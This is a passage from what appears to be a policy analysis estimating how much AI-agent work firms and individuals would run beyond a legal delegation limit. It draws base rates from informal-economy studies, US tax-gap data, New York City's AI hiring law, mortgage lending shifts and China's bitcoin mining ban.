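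Officials also lack information. Users, researchers and competitors examine products on the market but don't see internal systems. The proposed federal law would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but only if they already know which developer to ask. New York's RAISE Act makes large developers register, which identifies the companies but doesn't reveal what they run. SB 53 protects some employees who report risks, while the RAISE Act doesn't. Neither law gives officials an independent way to check what a company tells them.

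Kwon and Casper analysed legal texts and did not measure how companies behave, so their paper can't be used to set a value for n. It also concerns a few AI developers, whose internal systems are far more powerful than anything an ordinary firm would host. Still, officials would face much the same difficulty with a bank or retailer running agents on its own servers. The best counterargument is that on-site inspection is an affordable remedy. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. An authority could never do that for millions of small firms, but it might for the few hundred largest employers.

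### Splitting one sector

Professional and technical services are a good example because the sector has firms of every size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees have an estimated 19% of its payroll, which is their 2012 share scaled down in line with the later fall in the small-firm share. Firms with 20 to 499 employees then have 29%, and larger firms have 52%.

The values of f are based on an even split between routine computer work and long analytical projects, using the midpoints of the earlier ranges. This gives about 0.07 with one ordinary machine and 0.18 with a server. The smallest firms get 0.07, the largest get 0.18, and the middle size class gets 0.125, as if half of its firms had servers. All three classes have a u of 0.6, the average of the midpoints for legal work and bookkeeping, because large firms do more work internally but their clients also tend to check it more carefully.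 The values of n are placeholders based on the assumption that small firms are more willing to break the limit.

| Size class | Share of sector | f | u | n | Potential share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 employees | 19% | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.80% | 0.24% |
| 20–499 employees | 29% | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.18% | 0.44% |
| 500 or more employees | 52% | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.62% | 0.56% |
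| Whole sector | 100% | | | | 8.6% | 1.24% |

The shares in the table are percentages of the sector's value added, so the estimator still has to multiply the totals by the sector's share of GDP.

Without the split, the estimator would multiply the sector's average f of 0.143 by the u of 0.6 and the average n of 0.167 to get 1.43%. That is too high because the firms with the best hardware are assumed to be the least willing to use it illegally. If large firms were more willing than small ones, the unsplit estimate would be too low.

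Exempting firms with fewer than 20 employees would reduce the expected share only from 1.24% to 1.00%. Exempting all firms with fewer than 500 employees would reduce it to 0.56%.

The payroll weights leave out people who work alone, but this matters little here. Highfill and Strassner's figures for gross output, which is close to total sales, include businesses without employees. By those figures, firms with fewer than 20 employees produced 31% of the sector's gross output in 2012, the middle size class 28% and the largest firms 41%. With these weights, the potential share falls to 7.8% because more of the work is on weak hardware, while the expected share stays almost the same at 1.25%.

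The estimate depends far more on the value of n for large firms than for small ones. Raising n from 0.03 to 0.3 for large firms would raise the expected share from 0.84% to 2.4%, while the same change for firms under 20 employees would raise it only from 1.02% to 1.24%. An estimator with limited time should therefore look first for evidence on how large companies comply with rules that outsiders can't easily check, even though small firms seem more likely to break them.

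## Using the informal economy as a base rate

Nobody can observe n, the fraction of unchecked work that operators would move beyond a delegation limit, because no such limit exists. An estimator can start from a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases. The informal economy is the obvious candidate. People in every country produce and sell things without telling the authorities. Economists have estimated how much for well over a hundred countries, usually as a share of GDP, which makes the estimates roughly comparable with the expected share.

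### What the figures count

The informal economy, often called the shadow economy, is legal production that people hide from the authorities or never register. It includes a registered builder's unreported cash job and everything an unlicensed street vendor sells.

Estimates differ in what else they include. EY's *Shadow economy exposed* (2025), a study of 131 countries by the accounting and consulting firm, adds illegal goods that people buy willingly, such as drugs, and goods that households make for their own use. Corbellini (2025), in *Measuring Informal GDP Using Survey Data*, counts only the output of unregistered businesses, which excludes the builder's cash job. Medina and Schneider (2018), in *Shadow Economies Around the World*, aim to count only legal activities that people hide to avoid taxes, regulations or corrupt institutions. They concede that their method also counts some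 do-it-yourself work and favours between neighbours.

### How economists estimate hidden output

EY estimates hidden output from the amount of cash in use. People who hide a sale usually take cash for it, so a country with a lot of hidden trade should use more cash than its lawful trade would explain. EY uses a statistical model to attribute the extra cash to five drivers: tax rates, unemployment, the number of unpaid family workers, government effectiveness and the integrity of the legal system. For example, a one percentage point rise in tax rates is associated with an informal economy that is larger by 0.24% of GDP. To convert cash into GDP, EY has to assume that hidden cash changes hands as often as other cash, which it says is very difficult to verify.

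The most widely used statistical model is MIMIC, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It treats the size of the informal economy, η, as something nobody can observe but that has known causes and leaves traces. One equation makes η a weighted sum of causes such as taxes, unemployment and corruption:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

Further equations link η to indicators, such as the amount of cash in use or the share of people in official jobs:

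y₁ = λ₁η + ε₁, y₂ = λ₂η + ε₂, and so on

Here ζ and the ε terms are errors, and the software estimates the weights that best reproduce how the causes and indicators vary together. The result is only an index, because the model would fit the data equally well if η and every γ doubled while every λ halved. Researchers therefore need a figure from another source to convert the index into a percentage of GDP, a step called calibration.

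Surveys of managers are more direct, because managers know what their firms leave out of the accounts, though they may not admit it. The business school SSE Riga runs one every year in the Baltic countries. Its estimate combines unreported business income, unregistered employees and "envelope wages", the part of registered employees' pay that is kept off the books. According to SSE Riga's *Latvia's shadow economy remains high* (2026), envelope wages made up 47.1% of Latvia's informal economy in 2025.

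In developing countries, where much of the informal economy consists of unregistered businesses, labour and enterprise surveys work better. Corbellini multiplies the number of workers outside the formal sector by their average sales and, separately, by their average value added to get a probable lower and upper bound for each of 26 countries. *Database of informality measures* reviews 12 common measures and notes that surveys need fewer assumptions than models but cover fewer countries and years.

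National statistical offices also estimate hidden production, because they try to include it in GDP. They correct their data industry by industry. In 16 developed countries that Medina and Schneider list for 2011–12, these corrections ranged from 1% of GDP in Norway to 17.5% in Italy.

### Why one study finds 12% and another 32%

EY estimates that the informal economy was 11.8% of world GDP in 2023. Medina and Schneider report an average of 31.9% for 158 countries over 1991–2015. Much of the gap arises because EY weights countries by GDP, while Medina and Schneider weight them equally. Poor countries have small economies and large informal sectors (42.4% of GDP in low-income countries, compared with 5.9% in high-income ones, by EY's estimates), so equal weighting raises the average considerably.

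EY also publishes an equally weighted average, and Medina and Schneider publish annual figures, so the 20.1-percentage-point gap can be broken down by weighting and year.

| Average | Informal economy | Change from previous row | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medina and Schneider, equal weights, 1991–2015 | 31.9% | | |
| Medina and Schneider, equal weights, 2013 | 28.1% | −3.8 | Period |
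| EY, equal weights, 2013 | 21.3% | −6.8 | Method, definition and choice of countries |
| EY, equal weights, 2023 | 19.3% | −2.0 | Period |
| EY, weighted by GDP, 2023 | 11.8% | −7.5 | Weighting |

Weighting therefore accounts for 7.5 points, the difference in period for 5.8, and the difference in method for 6.8. Part of the 6.8 may come from different denominators. Medina and Schneider express hidden output as a percentage of official GDP, while EY describes its figure as a share of total GDP, including the unregistered part. If official GDP left out all hidden output, 28.1% of official GDP would be 21.9% of the total, close to EY's 21.3%. The real effect is smaller because statistical offices already include some hidden output in official GDP.

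The trend depends on weighting too. With each country's weight fixed at its 2023 level, EY's estimate fell from 17.7% in 2000 to 11.8% in 2023. With each year's actual weights, it fell only from 12.0% to 11.8%, because some large countries with big informal economies grew quickly. The fixed-weight comparison is more useful here because it reflects what happened within countries. The informal economy shrank in 119 of the 131 countries.

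### Estimates for single countries

World averages are of little use for an estimate of one country, and the estimates for single countries disagree more than the averages do. The table adds figures from *Mapping the Informal Economy Around the World with an Enhanced MIMIC Approach* (Asllani, Dell'Anno and Schneider, 2024), which covers 110 countries and finds that the informal economy averages 8.7% in high-income countries and 31.1% in the others. All figures are percentages of GDP.

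| Country | EY, 2023 | Asllani and colleagues, 2021–22 | Medina and Schneider, 2015 | SSE Riga, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.0 | – | 7.0 | – |
| Germany | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Finland | 6.6 | 2.5 | 13.3 | – |
| Greece | 12.0 | 6.7 | 26.5 | – |
| Estonia | 7.4 | 5.7 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| Latvia | 9.3 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 21.8 |
| Lithuania | 7.4 | 22.4 | 18.7 | 23.6 |

The methods agree on Germany but on little else. EY gives Estonia and Lithuania the same figure, while Asllani and colleagues put Lithuania's informal economy at four times Estonia's. The Baltic manager survey gives more than twice EY's figure for all three countries. It is also unclear whether Estonia's informal economy is growing or shrinking. EY estimates that it shrank by 2.5% of GDP between 2013 and 2023, but in the manager survey it grew from 14.9% in 2015 to 20.8% in 2025, the highest since the survey began.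 Year-to-year changes in that survey are less informative; SSE Riga found no statistically significant change in any of the three countries between 2024 and 2025.

The Finnish Tax Administration's *Estimates of the shadow economy* lists estimates for Finland ranging from 2.5% to 20% of GDP and states that the shadow economy has no generally accepted definition. The lowest and highest estimates both come from MIMIC models. Schneider, who has worked on MIMIC for decades, put Finland at 11.4% for 2020 in a 2022 paper and at about 2.5% in his 2024 paper with Asllani.

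The authority's analysts say they don't find one of the studies reliable. That study, by the European Commission, used labour data to estimate that undeclared work made up 7.8% of private-sector labour in 2019. The authority itself estimates that undeclared pay comes to less than 1% of employees' wages, but about 10% of the business income of the self-employed.

### The dispute over MIMIC

Critics of MIMIC, most persistently the economist Trevor Breusch, argue that researchers choose the causes and indicators arbitrarily and that the final percentages depend on the calibration. *Database of informality measures* lists three standard objections: GDP appears in the model as both a cause and an indicator, the level of informality comes from another study, and the weights change with the choice of variables and countries.

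Medina and Schneider answer the first objection well. In one test they replaced GDP with satellite measurements of how bright each country's lights are at night, and in another they left GDP out altogether. The results were similar both times.

Their answer on the level is weaker. They took 49 countries with survey-based estimates and gave every other country the figure of a similar one among the 49. The resulting country ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with MIMIC's. When they sorted countries into three bands (below 20% of GDP, 20% to 40%, and above 40%), the two methods agreed for just over 60% of them, which is modest support given how wide the bands are.

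Statisticians have also complained that MIMIC figures are about three times as large as those of statistical offices. Medina and Schneider reply that about a third of the MIMIC figure is do-it-yourself work, neighbourly help, smuggling and lawfully bought materials, and that the rest is close to what surveys find. Their best example is Estonia in 2015, where the corrected figure of 15.3% almost matches two surveys, at 14.9% and 15.0%. But they start from an uncorrected 23.5%, whereas the appendix to the same paper gives 18.5% for that year, which the same correction would reduce to about 12%. They also show that MIMIC gives lower figures than the statistical offices in seven of eight African countries, so the method doesn't always overestimate. In a later paper, *Shedding Light on the Shadow Economy* (2020), they report that a modified model gives results similar to those of 23 statistical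 offices.

Asllani and colleagues accept much of the criticism and calibrate their model to official data, using statistical offices' figures for high-income countries and data on informal jobs for most others. This makes the levels easier to defend, but they now come largely from the official data, and the model adds little. Ireland's estimate, for example, stays between 4.15% and 4.17% for 25 years. The definitions also differ between the two groups of countries, so part of the difference between 8.7% and 31.1% may not be real.

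The economist Gebhard Kirchgässner pointed out that MIMIC assumes that taxes and regulation cause informality, so nobody can use its results to test whether they do. Medina and Schneider agree. An estimator therefore can't use a MIMIC series to work out how much more evasion a stricter delegation limit would cause. The same caution applies to forecasts. For example, IAW, a German research institute, uses forecasts of GDP, unemployment and inflation to predict that Germany's informal economy will grow slightly in 2026.

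MIMIC seems acceptable for roughly ranking countries by the size of their informal economies, but poor for estimating the size itself. Anyone estimating the size should prefer statistical offices' figures where they exist, and otherwise show the range across methods.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

An operator who breaks a delegation limit has to hide only who did the work, whereas a builder who takes cash has to hide the sale itself. The operator can still send an invoice, accept a bank transfer and pay tax on the income. Many firms that could never hide their sales could therefore break the limit, which raises the estimate above the informal-economy figure.

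The customer's role supports the same conclusion. EY separates hidden sales in which buyer and seller agree on a lower price for cash from those in which the buyer happens to pay cash and doesn't know that the seller won't report it. The second kind usually makes up a larger share in rich countries. Work by a self-hosted agent would resemble it, because the client wouldn't have to agree to anything or even know about it.

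This difference also means that the usual methods, apart from manager surveys, would miss the activity, because demand for cash wouldn't rise and the output would appear in GDP as normal. Once a limit was in force, researchers could use a survey like SSE Riga's to ask managers how much work firms delegate beyond it. The answers would be a much better guide than any base rate.

Informal work and over-limit agent use are also concentrated in different industries. Informal work is common where customers pay cash and labour is the main cost, as in construction and cleaning. In Latvia in 2025, SSE Riga found the highest informal share in construction (29.5%) and the lowest in wholesale trade (15.6%). Agents do digital work, and the earlier range for f in work done mainly in person was 0.01 to 0.08, so they couldn't produce 29.5% of construction's value added even if every builder broke the limit.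 This difference lowers the estimate for construction, care and restaurants, and raises it for software, design and office services, where income is harder to hide than an agent.

Informal businesses are usually tiny and less productive than formal ones. In Corbellini's data for India in 2022, registered firms averaged about 21 workers and $756,000 in yearly sales, while unregistered ones averaged fewer than two workers and $5,000. Registered firms therefore sold about 12 times as much per worker. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the survey of registered firms leaves out those with fewer than five employees. But in 25 of the 26 countries, the informal sector had a larger share of jobs than of GDP.

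Economists disagree about why these businesses stay small. Some of the businesses are a last resort for people close to poverty, who lack the skills and capital to run anything larger. Agents would help them little. Others stay small to escape notice, or because they can't get loans and large customers without registering. Agents could loosen these constraints considerably. An operator could expand by adding graphics cards instead of employees, who might report the operation, and a registered firm that broke only the delegation limit would keep its bank loan and its customers. One hidden operation could then produce far more than a typical informal business, which raises the estimate. The operator's hardware would still limit the effect.

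Asllani and colleagues find that poverty increases informality in poorer countries but has no significant effect in high-income ones. Few people would need to break a delegation limit to survive, so figures from poor countries are a bad guide, and an estimator should use only countries with similar incomes.

Motive is the hardest difference to assess. EY attributes 67.1% of the informal economy in high-income countries to tax rates, but an operator who breaks a delegation limit may save no tax. If only the remaining third carried over, Germany's 6.8% would shrink to about 2.2%. However, Asllani and colleagues find no significant effect of tax revenue on informality, so economists haven't settled how much taxes matter. Employers also hide some work to avoid rules on minimum wages, working hours or safety, which is closer to an operator's motive for breaking a delegation limit.

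The operator would save labour costs instead of tax, and this saving could be larger. Suppose taxes and social contributions take 40% of labour costs. An employer who hides $100 of labour costs saves $40. An employer who gives the same work to an agent saves the whole $100, minus the cost of the machine and of correcting its mistakes. This saving would raise the estimate under a strict cap on delegation, but the estimate should be far below the informal-economy figure under an approval rule that a quick signature satisfies.

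Finally, informal economies developed over a long time. Asllani and colleagues find that lasting features of a country, such as its culture and attitudes to tax, matter much more than anything a government can change quickly. People would not yet be in the habit of evading a new delegation limit, which lowers the estimate for the first few years. Firms that ran their own agents before the limit are an exception, because they could break it by continuing to run them.

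The informal-economy figure probably underestimates how much output agents could move in digital services under a strict cap and overestimates it for most other combinations of sector and rule.

### How to use the figure

An estimator shouldn't use the informal-economy figure as n, because it is a share of the whole economy, while n is a share of only the work that agents could do unchecked. As EY points out, much of GDP comes from governments and large companies that are unlikely to hide output. Suppose 7% of GDP is hidden, and only businesses that produce 20% of GDP could hide any output. Those businesses then hide 35% of what they produce. If the potential share is 8%, an n of 0.07 gives an expected share of 0.56%, and an n of 0.35 gives 2.8%. Nobody knows the true value of the 20%, so this calculation shows how large the error could be but can't supply n.

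Figures for single sectors are even less suitable. The difference between Latvia's 29.5% for construction and 22.3% for services may only reflect how customers pay, but using these figures would make builders seem more likely than accountants to break a limit on AI.

The estimator can check the total by adding up the expected share for all sectors and comparing it with several recent estimates of the same country's informal economy. For Germany, these run from about 7% to 8%, so a total of 2% would not be suspicious. A total of 15% would mean that a new kind of evasion was twice as large as all existing hidden production, and the estimator would have to explain why, for example by pointing to a strict cap and to sales that nobody needs to hide. For Latvia, the estimates run from 9% to 22%, so the check would reveal only very large errors.

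With the agents of December 2026, almost any estimate for a rich country will pass this check. In the earlier example of professional and technical services, a sector that suits agents well, the potential share was 8.6% of the sector's value added. The share for a whole economy is probably lower, because so much other work is done in person. Even if every operator broke the limit wherever nobody checked, the total might not exceed Germany's informal economy. The check will become more useful as f rises. Until then, a total below the informal-economy figure is little evidence that the values of n are right.

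## Using compliance records and past shifts of activity as base rates

Cases where someone measured how much of an activity broke a rule give a better base rate for n, the fraction of unchecked work that operators would move beyond a limit. The best measurements come from income tax. New York City's law on hiring software, two industries that moved after rules tightened, and surveys of employees who use unapproved AI cover parts of the problem that tax data miss. None of these cases involves a delegation limit, so their rates all need adjusting for how much outsiders can see and how much the operator stands to gain.

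### Income tax with and without third-party reports

US income tax is a useful comparison because the same law applies to income the authorities can easily check and income they can't. Employers report wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), so an employee who understates a salary is likely to be caught. The IRS gets little or no such information about most self-employed people's profits. *Tax Gap* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that in tax years 2014–2016 taxpayers misreported about 1% of income where third-party reporting was substantial and about 55% where there was little or none.

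The 55% fits the definition of n much better than an informal-economy total does, because its denominator is income that outsiders can't readily check. The 1% is for checked income, and the formula leaves out any checked work that moves beyond the limit. This omission seems to cause little error. If u is 0.5 and n is 0.3, their product is 0.15, and a 1% breach rate in the checked half would add only 0.005.

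The overall compliance rate would be a poor substitute because it mixes wages with the income of sole proprietors. Americans pay about 85% of their federal taxes voluntarily and on time, which would give an n of 0.15.

Ordinary tax audits would also give a misleading rate, because the IRS picks returns that look suspicious. The 55% is based on a research programme that audits a random sample, drawn more heavily from some groups than others. The programme covered about 14,200 returns for 2015. For 2016 the IRS cut the sample to about 3,400 and included only returns that claimed certain tax credits, so GAO's own analysis of sole proprietors uses returns for 2014 and 2015.

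Even careful examiners miss some income, so the IRS compares examiners who audited similar items and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return. This adjustment raised the estimated tax lost to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so it accounts for nearly half of the total. For sole proprietors' income, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

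GAO warns that the IRS hasn't investigated what explains the adjustment. It could be too small if every examiner misses some kinds of evasion, or too large if the examiners who find the most are sometimes wrong. The IRS can't resolve this by auditing the same taxpayer twice. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns alongside the usual examiners and generally found different problems, which suggests that even the best ordinary examiner misses a lot on complicated returns.

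The IRS's newer tax gap totals can't show whether taxpayers' behaviour changed. IRS (2024) projects a gap of $696 billion for 2022 and attributes the increase to economic growth and changing sources of income, not to a change in behaviour. But the largest parts of the projection assume that compliance rates stayed the same, according to IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024).

### Why 55% is a ceiling for most work

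Without the adjustment for undetected evasion, the 55% figure would be much lower. Suppose a sole proprietor earns $100 and reports $45. If the adjustment inflated the missing $55 as much as it inflated the tax lost on such income, examiners found only about $23 of it. They therefore knew about $68 of income, 34% of which was unreported. The true rate is probably above 34%, since examiners miss some income, but the difference between 34% and 55% depends on the statistical method.

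A sole proprietor's taxable income is also profit, whereas n is a share of work. Take a shop owner with $100,000 in sales and $60,000 in costs. If the owner leaves out $10,000 of sales and invents $5,000 of costs, reported profit falls from $40,000 to $25,000. False entries worth 15% of sales have understated profit by 37.5%. Hiding 55% of this shop's profit would take false entries worth only 22% of sales. The correction is smaller for a consultant or translator, whose low costs make profit most of what clients pay.

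Honest mistakes probably explain less underreporting than one might expect. The IRS can't separate them from deliberate evasion. In GAO's analysis of examiners' findings, about 65% of sole proprietors underreported their income, by $13,500 on average, while 7.5% overreported it, by about $3,500. If innocent errors were equally likely to go in either direction, they would explain only about 3% of the underreporting. They could explain more if they usually favour the taxpayer, as forgetting a sale does.

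A bigger difference is that a sole proprietor can keep a secret alone. A company with 200 employees that ran agents beyond a limit would need many of those employees to stay quiet, including some who might fear for their jobs. Any of them could report the company, so their knowledge works somewhat like a third-party report. Hiding a sale also brings a guaranteed tax saving, whereas an agent saves money only if its work is good enough to use. Some people comply anyway, and examiners found that 28% of sole proprietors had reported their income correctly.

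The comparison between 1% and 55% isn't an experiment either. People who want to hide income may choose self-employment because it makes hiding easier, so giving wage earners the same opportunity might not raise their misreporting to 55%.

For these reasons, 55% is a sensible upper value for people who work alone and too high for almost everyone else. The share could be higher under a very strict cap on delegation, which could offer operators a larger gain than tax evasion does without requiring them to hide any money. An estimator who sets n above 0.55 should have a reason of that kind.

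### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to a delegation limit than tax law, which is old and well understood. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The study found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

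The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can run identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. We therefore can't conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

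Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether anyone broke a rule. The employer may not use such a tool, may still be looking for an auditor, may email its notices to applicants, or may have done an audit and kept it private. The sample was mainly employers of recent Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about jobs outside the professions.

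The violation rate implied by the 18 audits depends almost entirely on how many of the sampled employers the law covered, which nobody outside these companies knows. The audits came from 4.6% of the sample. If the law covered 5% of the sample, nearly every covered employer complied. If it covered 10%, about 54% of covered employers failed to post an audit, and if it covered half, about 91% failed to.

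A wider search had the same problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report finding 116 audits by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Such software often includes AI, but much of it may fall outside the legal definition.

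The clearest evidence of deliberate breaches comes from interviews with auditors in a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Nobody knows how many clients did this, but they had a clear motive, because fines for one continuing violation could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Firms might avoid a register of AI agents for a similar reason. Even if the form took only ten minutes to fill in, they might worry about what customers, unions or tax officials could do with the answers.

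### What officials found when they looked

Official findings are no better as a measure of n. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

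These numbers don't amount to a 53% violation rate. One company can have several problems, and the Comptroller's staff called the ones they found potential. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the city took the 32 companies from earlier studies that had identified employers with published audits. The review therefore left out everyone who had ignored the law completely. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells help with such audits, so it has a reason to stress the risk of enforcement, but this detail about the sample makes the Comptroller's finding less dramatic.

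Authorities can miss many violations. The tax agency's adjustment roughly doubles what its examiners find. In New York, a second set of reviewers found 17 times as many possible problems as the first in documents the companies had already published. For the first few years of a new AI rule, an estimator shouldn't treat the authority's count of violations as even a rough guide to the true number.

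Complaints were also a poor measure of non-compliance. The city relied on them to find offenders, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

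Enforcement may have improved since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Any compliance rate from 2023 to 2025 could soon be out of date.

Some employers changed their behaviour without any pressure from the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some stopped using the tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. A new rule can therefore reduce the use of AI even when hardly anyone enforces it, which is a reason not to assume a high n for firms with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

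Many firms would probably respond to a vague delegation limit as New York's employers did, by deciding that it didn't apply to them. If a court would agree, the work isn't beyond the limit, and the estimator should lower f. Only work that the limit clearly covers should count towards n. Otherwise the estimator would be counting lawful reinterpretation as evasion, and the total could be far too high.

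### Mortgage lending after the financial crisis

For a limit that has just come into force, an estimator needs to know how fast activity moves when a rule changes. Tax and hiring data can't show this because they only measure how many people comply at a single point in time.

Between 2007 and 2015, US mortgage lending shifted slowly and lawfully toward non-banks, which make loans without taking deposits and face lighter supervision than banks. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues used a simple model to separate the causes. In an early version of their paper, they attributed about 55% of the growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 35% to financial technology. In the version published in 2018, they put the shares at roughly 60% and 30%. Both sets of estimates depend on the model, since nobody can observe how the market would have developed under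 the old rules.

To compare this with n, the estimator needs the share of the banks' business that moved because of regulation. If non-banks went from 25% of the market to 50%, banks lost a third of their original share. Regulation would account for 55% to 60% of that loss, or about a fifth of the banks' original business. If non-banks went from 15% to 30%, the answer would be about a tenth. So perhaps 10% to 20% of the regulated activity moved because of the rules over eight years.

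Customers and lenders broke no law by doing this, so the comparison is limited and best fits a firm that sends its work to an exempt company. For unlawful movement, 10% to 20% is probably too high where a similar lawful route exists, because few firms would choose the illegal one. Since technology caused part of the growth, the estimate should also leave out work that would have moved to private machines without the limit.

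### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining moved much faster. Miners run computers that compete to process transactions and earn new coins, so they need hardware and electricity but no clients. China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*), before the government cracked down on all mining in June 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that global mining power dropped by 38% that month, and that groups of miners that pool their computing power reported none in China in July and August.

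Some mining moved abroad. Between April and August, the United States' share of global mining power rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. These gains overstate the movement, because other countries' shares would have risen even if no machine had left China. But global mining power recovered by 20% over July and August, which suggests that miners were already setting up equipment elsewhere.

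Then, in September, China's reported share jumped from zero to 22.3%. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that miners probably could not have found or built so many hidden sites in a single month. More likely, many had kept mining in secret and disguised their location, then became less cautious once the first shock had passed. The zeros for July and August were therefore wrong, and they made the ban look completely successful.

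The data allow a rough estimate of how much mining continued illegally. If China still had its April share of 46% when the ban came, and mining elsewhere didn't change, the 38% drop in global mining power left about 8 percentage points, or 17% of China's mining, still running in June. By January 2022, global mining power had returned to about its level before the ban, and China's reported share was 21.1%. Within seven months, covert mining may therefore have amounted to nearly half of what China had before the ban.

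It also lasted, as a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) ranks China third in global mining at the end of October 2025, with a 14% share. The lower share isn't evidence that enforcement eventually worked, because it comes from a different tracker and a smaller share can still mean more machines if the global total has grown.

Miners had already paid for their machines and would lose income if they stopped, which is the most relevant point for an estimate. A firm that ran its own agents before a delegation limit would be in a similar position, while one that had to buy hardware and learn to use it would have less reason to start. Agents are also harder to find than mining operations, because a workstation uses far less electricity than a building full of mining computers.

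Other differences lower the estimate. China banned mining completely, so miners had no lawful mining business there to lose by evading the ban. Under a delegation limit, most firms would still have plenty of lawful business, which they would put at risk by evading the limit. Miners can also earn bitcoin from anywhere in the world without identifying themselves, and few consultants or design studios could sell their work so anonymously.

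### Employees who use AI without approval

Surveys of unapproved AI use at work get closest to the behaviour in question, but most come from organisations with something to sell. Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index* surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI products to the employers who might worry about this finding. Many employers also had no rule about AI tools at the time, so workers who brought their own didn't necessarily break one.

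*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Melbourne survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that went against company policy. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, helped pay for the survey. Gartner, which ran the survey of cybersecurity leaders mentioned earlier, sells advice to such leaders.

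A sponsor's interest doesn't make a survey wrong, and people may well under-report their own misconduct. The main problem is that all three surveys count people or organisations, while n is a share of work. With half of employees breaking a limit, n would be 0.05 if they did so for a tenth of the work they could have given to an agent, and 0.25 if they did so for half of it. The surveys can't distinguish between these cases. They also mostly concern online services, which are easier to start using than a private model, and breaking a company policy is less frightening than breaking a law.

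A company's management may not know how much its staff delegate to AI agents. A large firm could try in good faith to comply with a cap on delegation and still exceed it because of what employees do on their own computers.

### Ranges for n

The table assumes a strict cap on delegation that has been in force for about two years, except in the row on approval rules. Each range is a judgement based on the most similar case, adjusted for the differences described above.

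For people working alone, n ranges from about 0.20 to 0.55. The upper value is the full 55%, and the lower is roughly what remains of it after converting profit into sales for a business with high costs. For firms with staff, the upper value falls to about the 34% that examiners found, because more people would have to keep the secret. Large firms start lower still, since they have more to lose and more employees who might report them, but New York's experience is a reason not to assume n is close to zero. Where a firm could lawfully pass the work to an exempt company, n should be at most 0.10.

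| Kind of work given to agents | Nearest case | What the case shows | Range for n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital work sold by people working alone | Self-employed income with little third-party reporting | 34–55% of income misreported | 0.20–0.55 |
| Work already on the operator's own machines before the limit | Bitcoin mining in China | About 17% continued at first, 46% after seven months | 0.15–0.50 |
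| Work in small and medium-sized firms with staff | Self-employed income, adjusted for staff who could report a breach | No direct measurement | 0.10–0.35 |
| In-house work in large firms | New York's hiring law | Some withdrew, some hid audits, no violation rate | 0.03–0.30 |
| Work employees delegate without telling their employer | Surveys of unapproved AI use | Almost half of AI users admit some breach | 0.05–0.25 |
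| Decisions about individuals that need human approval | New York's hiring law | Employers decide whether the rule covers them | 0.02–0.30 |
| Work that an exempt firm could lawfully do instead | Mortgage lending by non-banks | 10–20% moved lawfully over eight years | 0–0.10 |

For approval rules, the low end of the range suits a rule that a quick signature satisfies, and the high end suits one that requires a real review of every case. In the first months of any limit, the estimator should use the lower part of each range, except for work that was already running on private machines. The mining figures suggest that many operators of even that work would stop at first, then start again once they saw how little officials could find.

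Some work fits two rows. For example, a freelance programmer who ran an agent before the limit fits both of the first two, and a reasonable range is their overlap, 0.20 to 0.50. When two rows' ranges differ more than these do, the number of people who would have to keep quiet is probably the best guide.

The placeholder values of n in the earlier professional and technical services example all fall within these ranges. Replacing them with the full ranges, and applying the row for firms with staff to both smaller groups, gives an expected share between 0.5% and 2.7% of the sector's value added, compared with 1.24% in the example. Large firms account for more than half of that spread.

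## Checking the estimate against present use and available hardware

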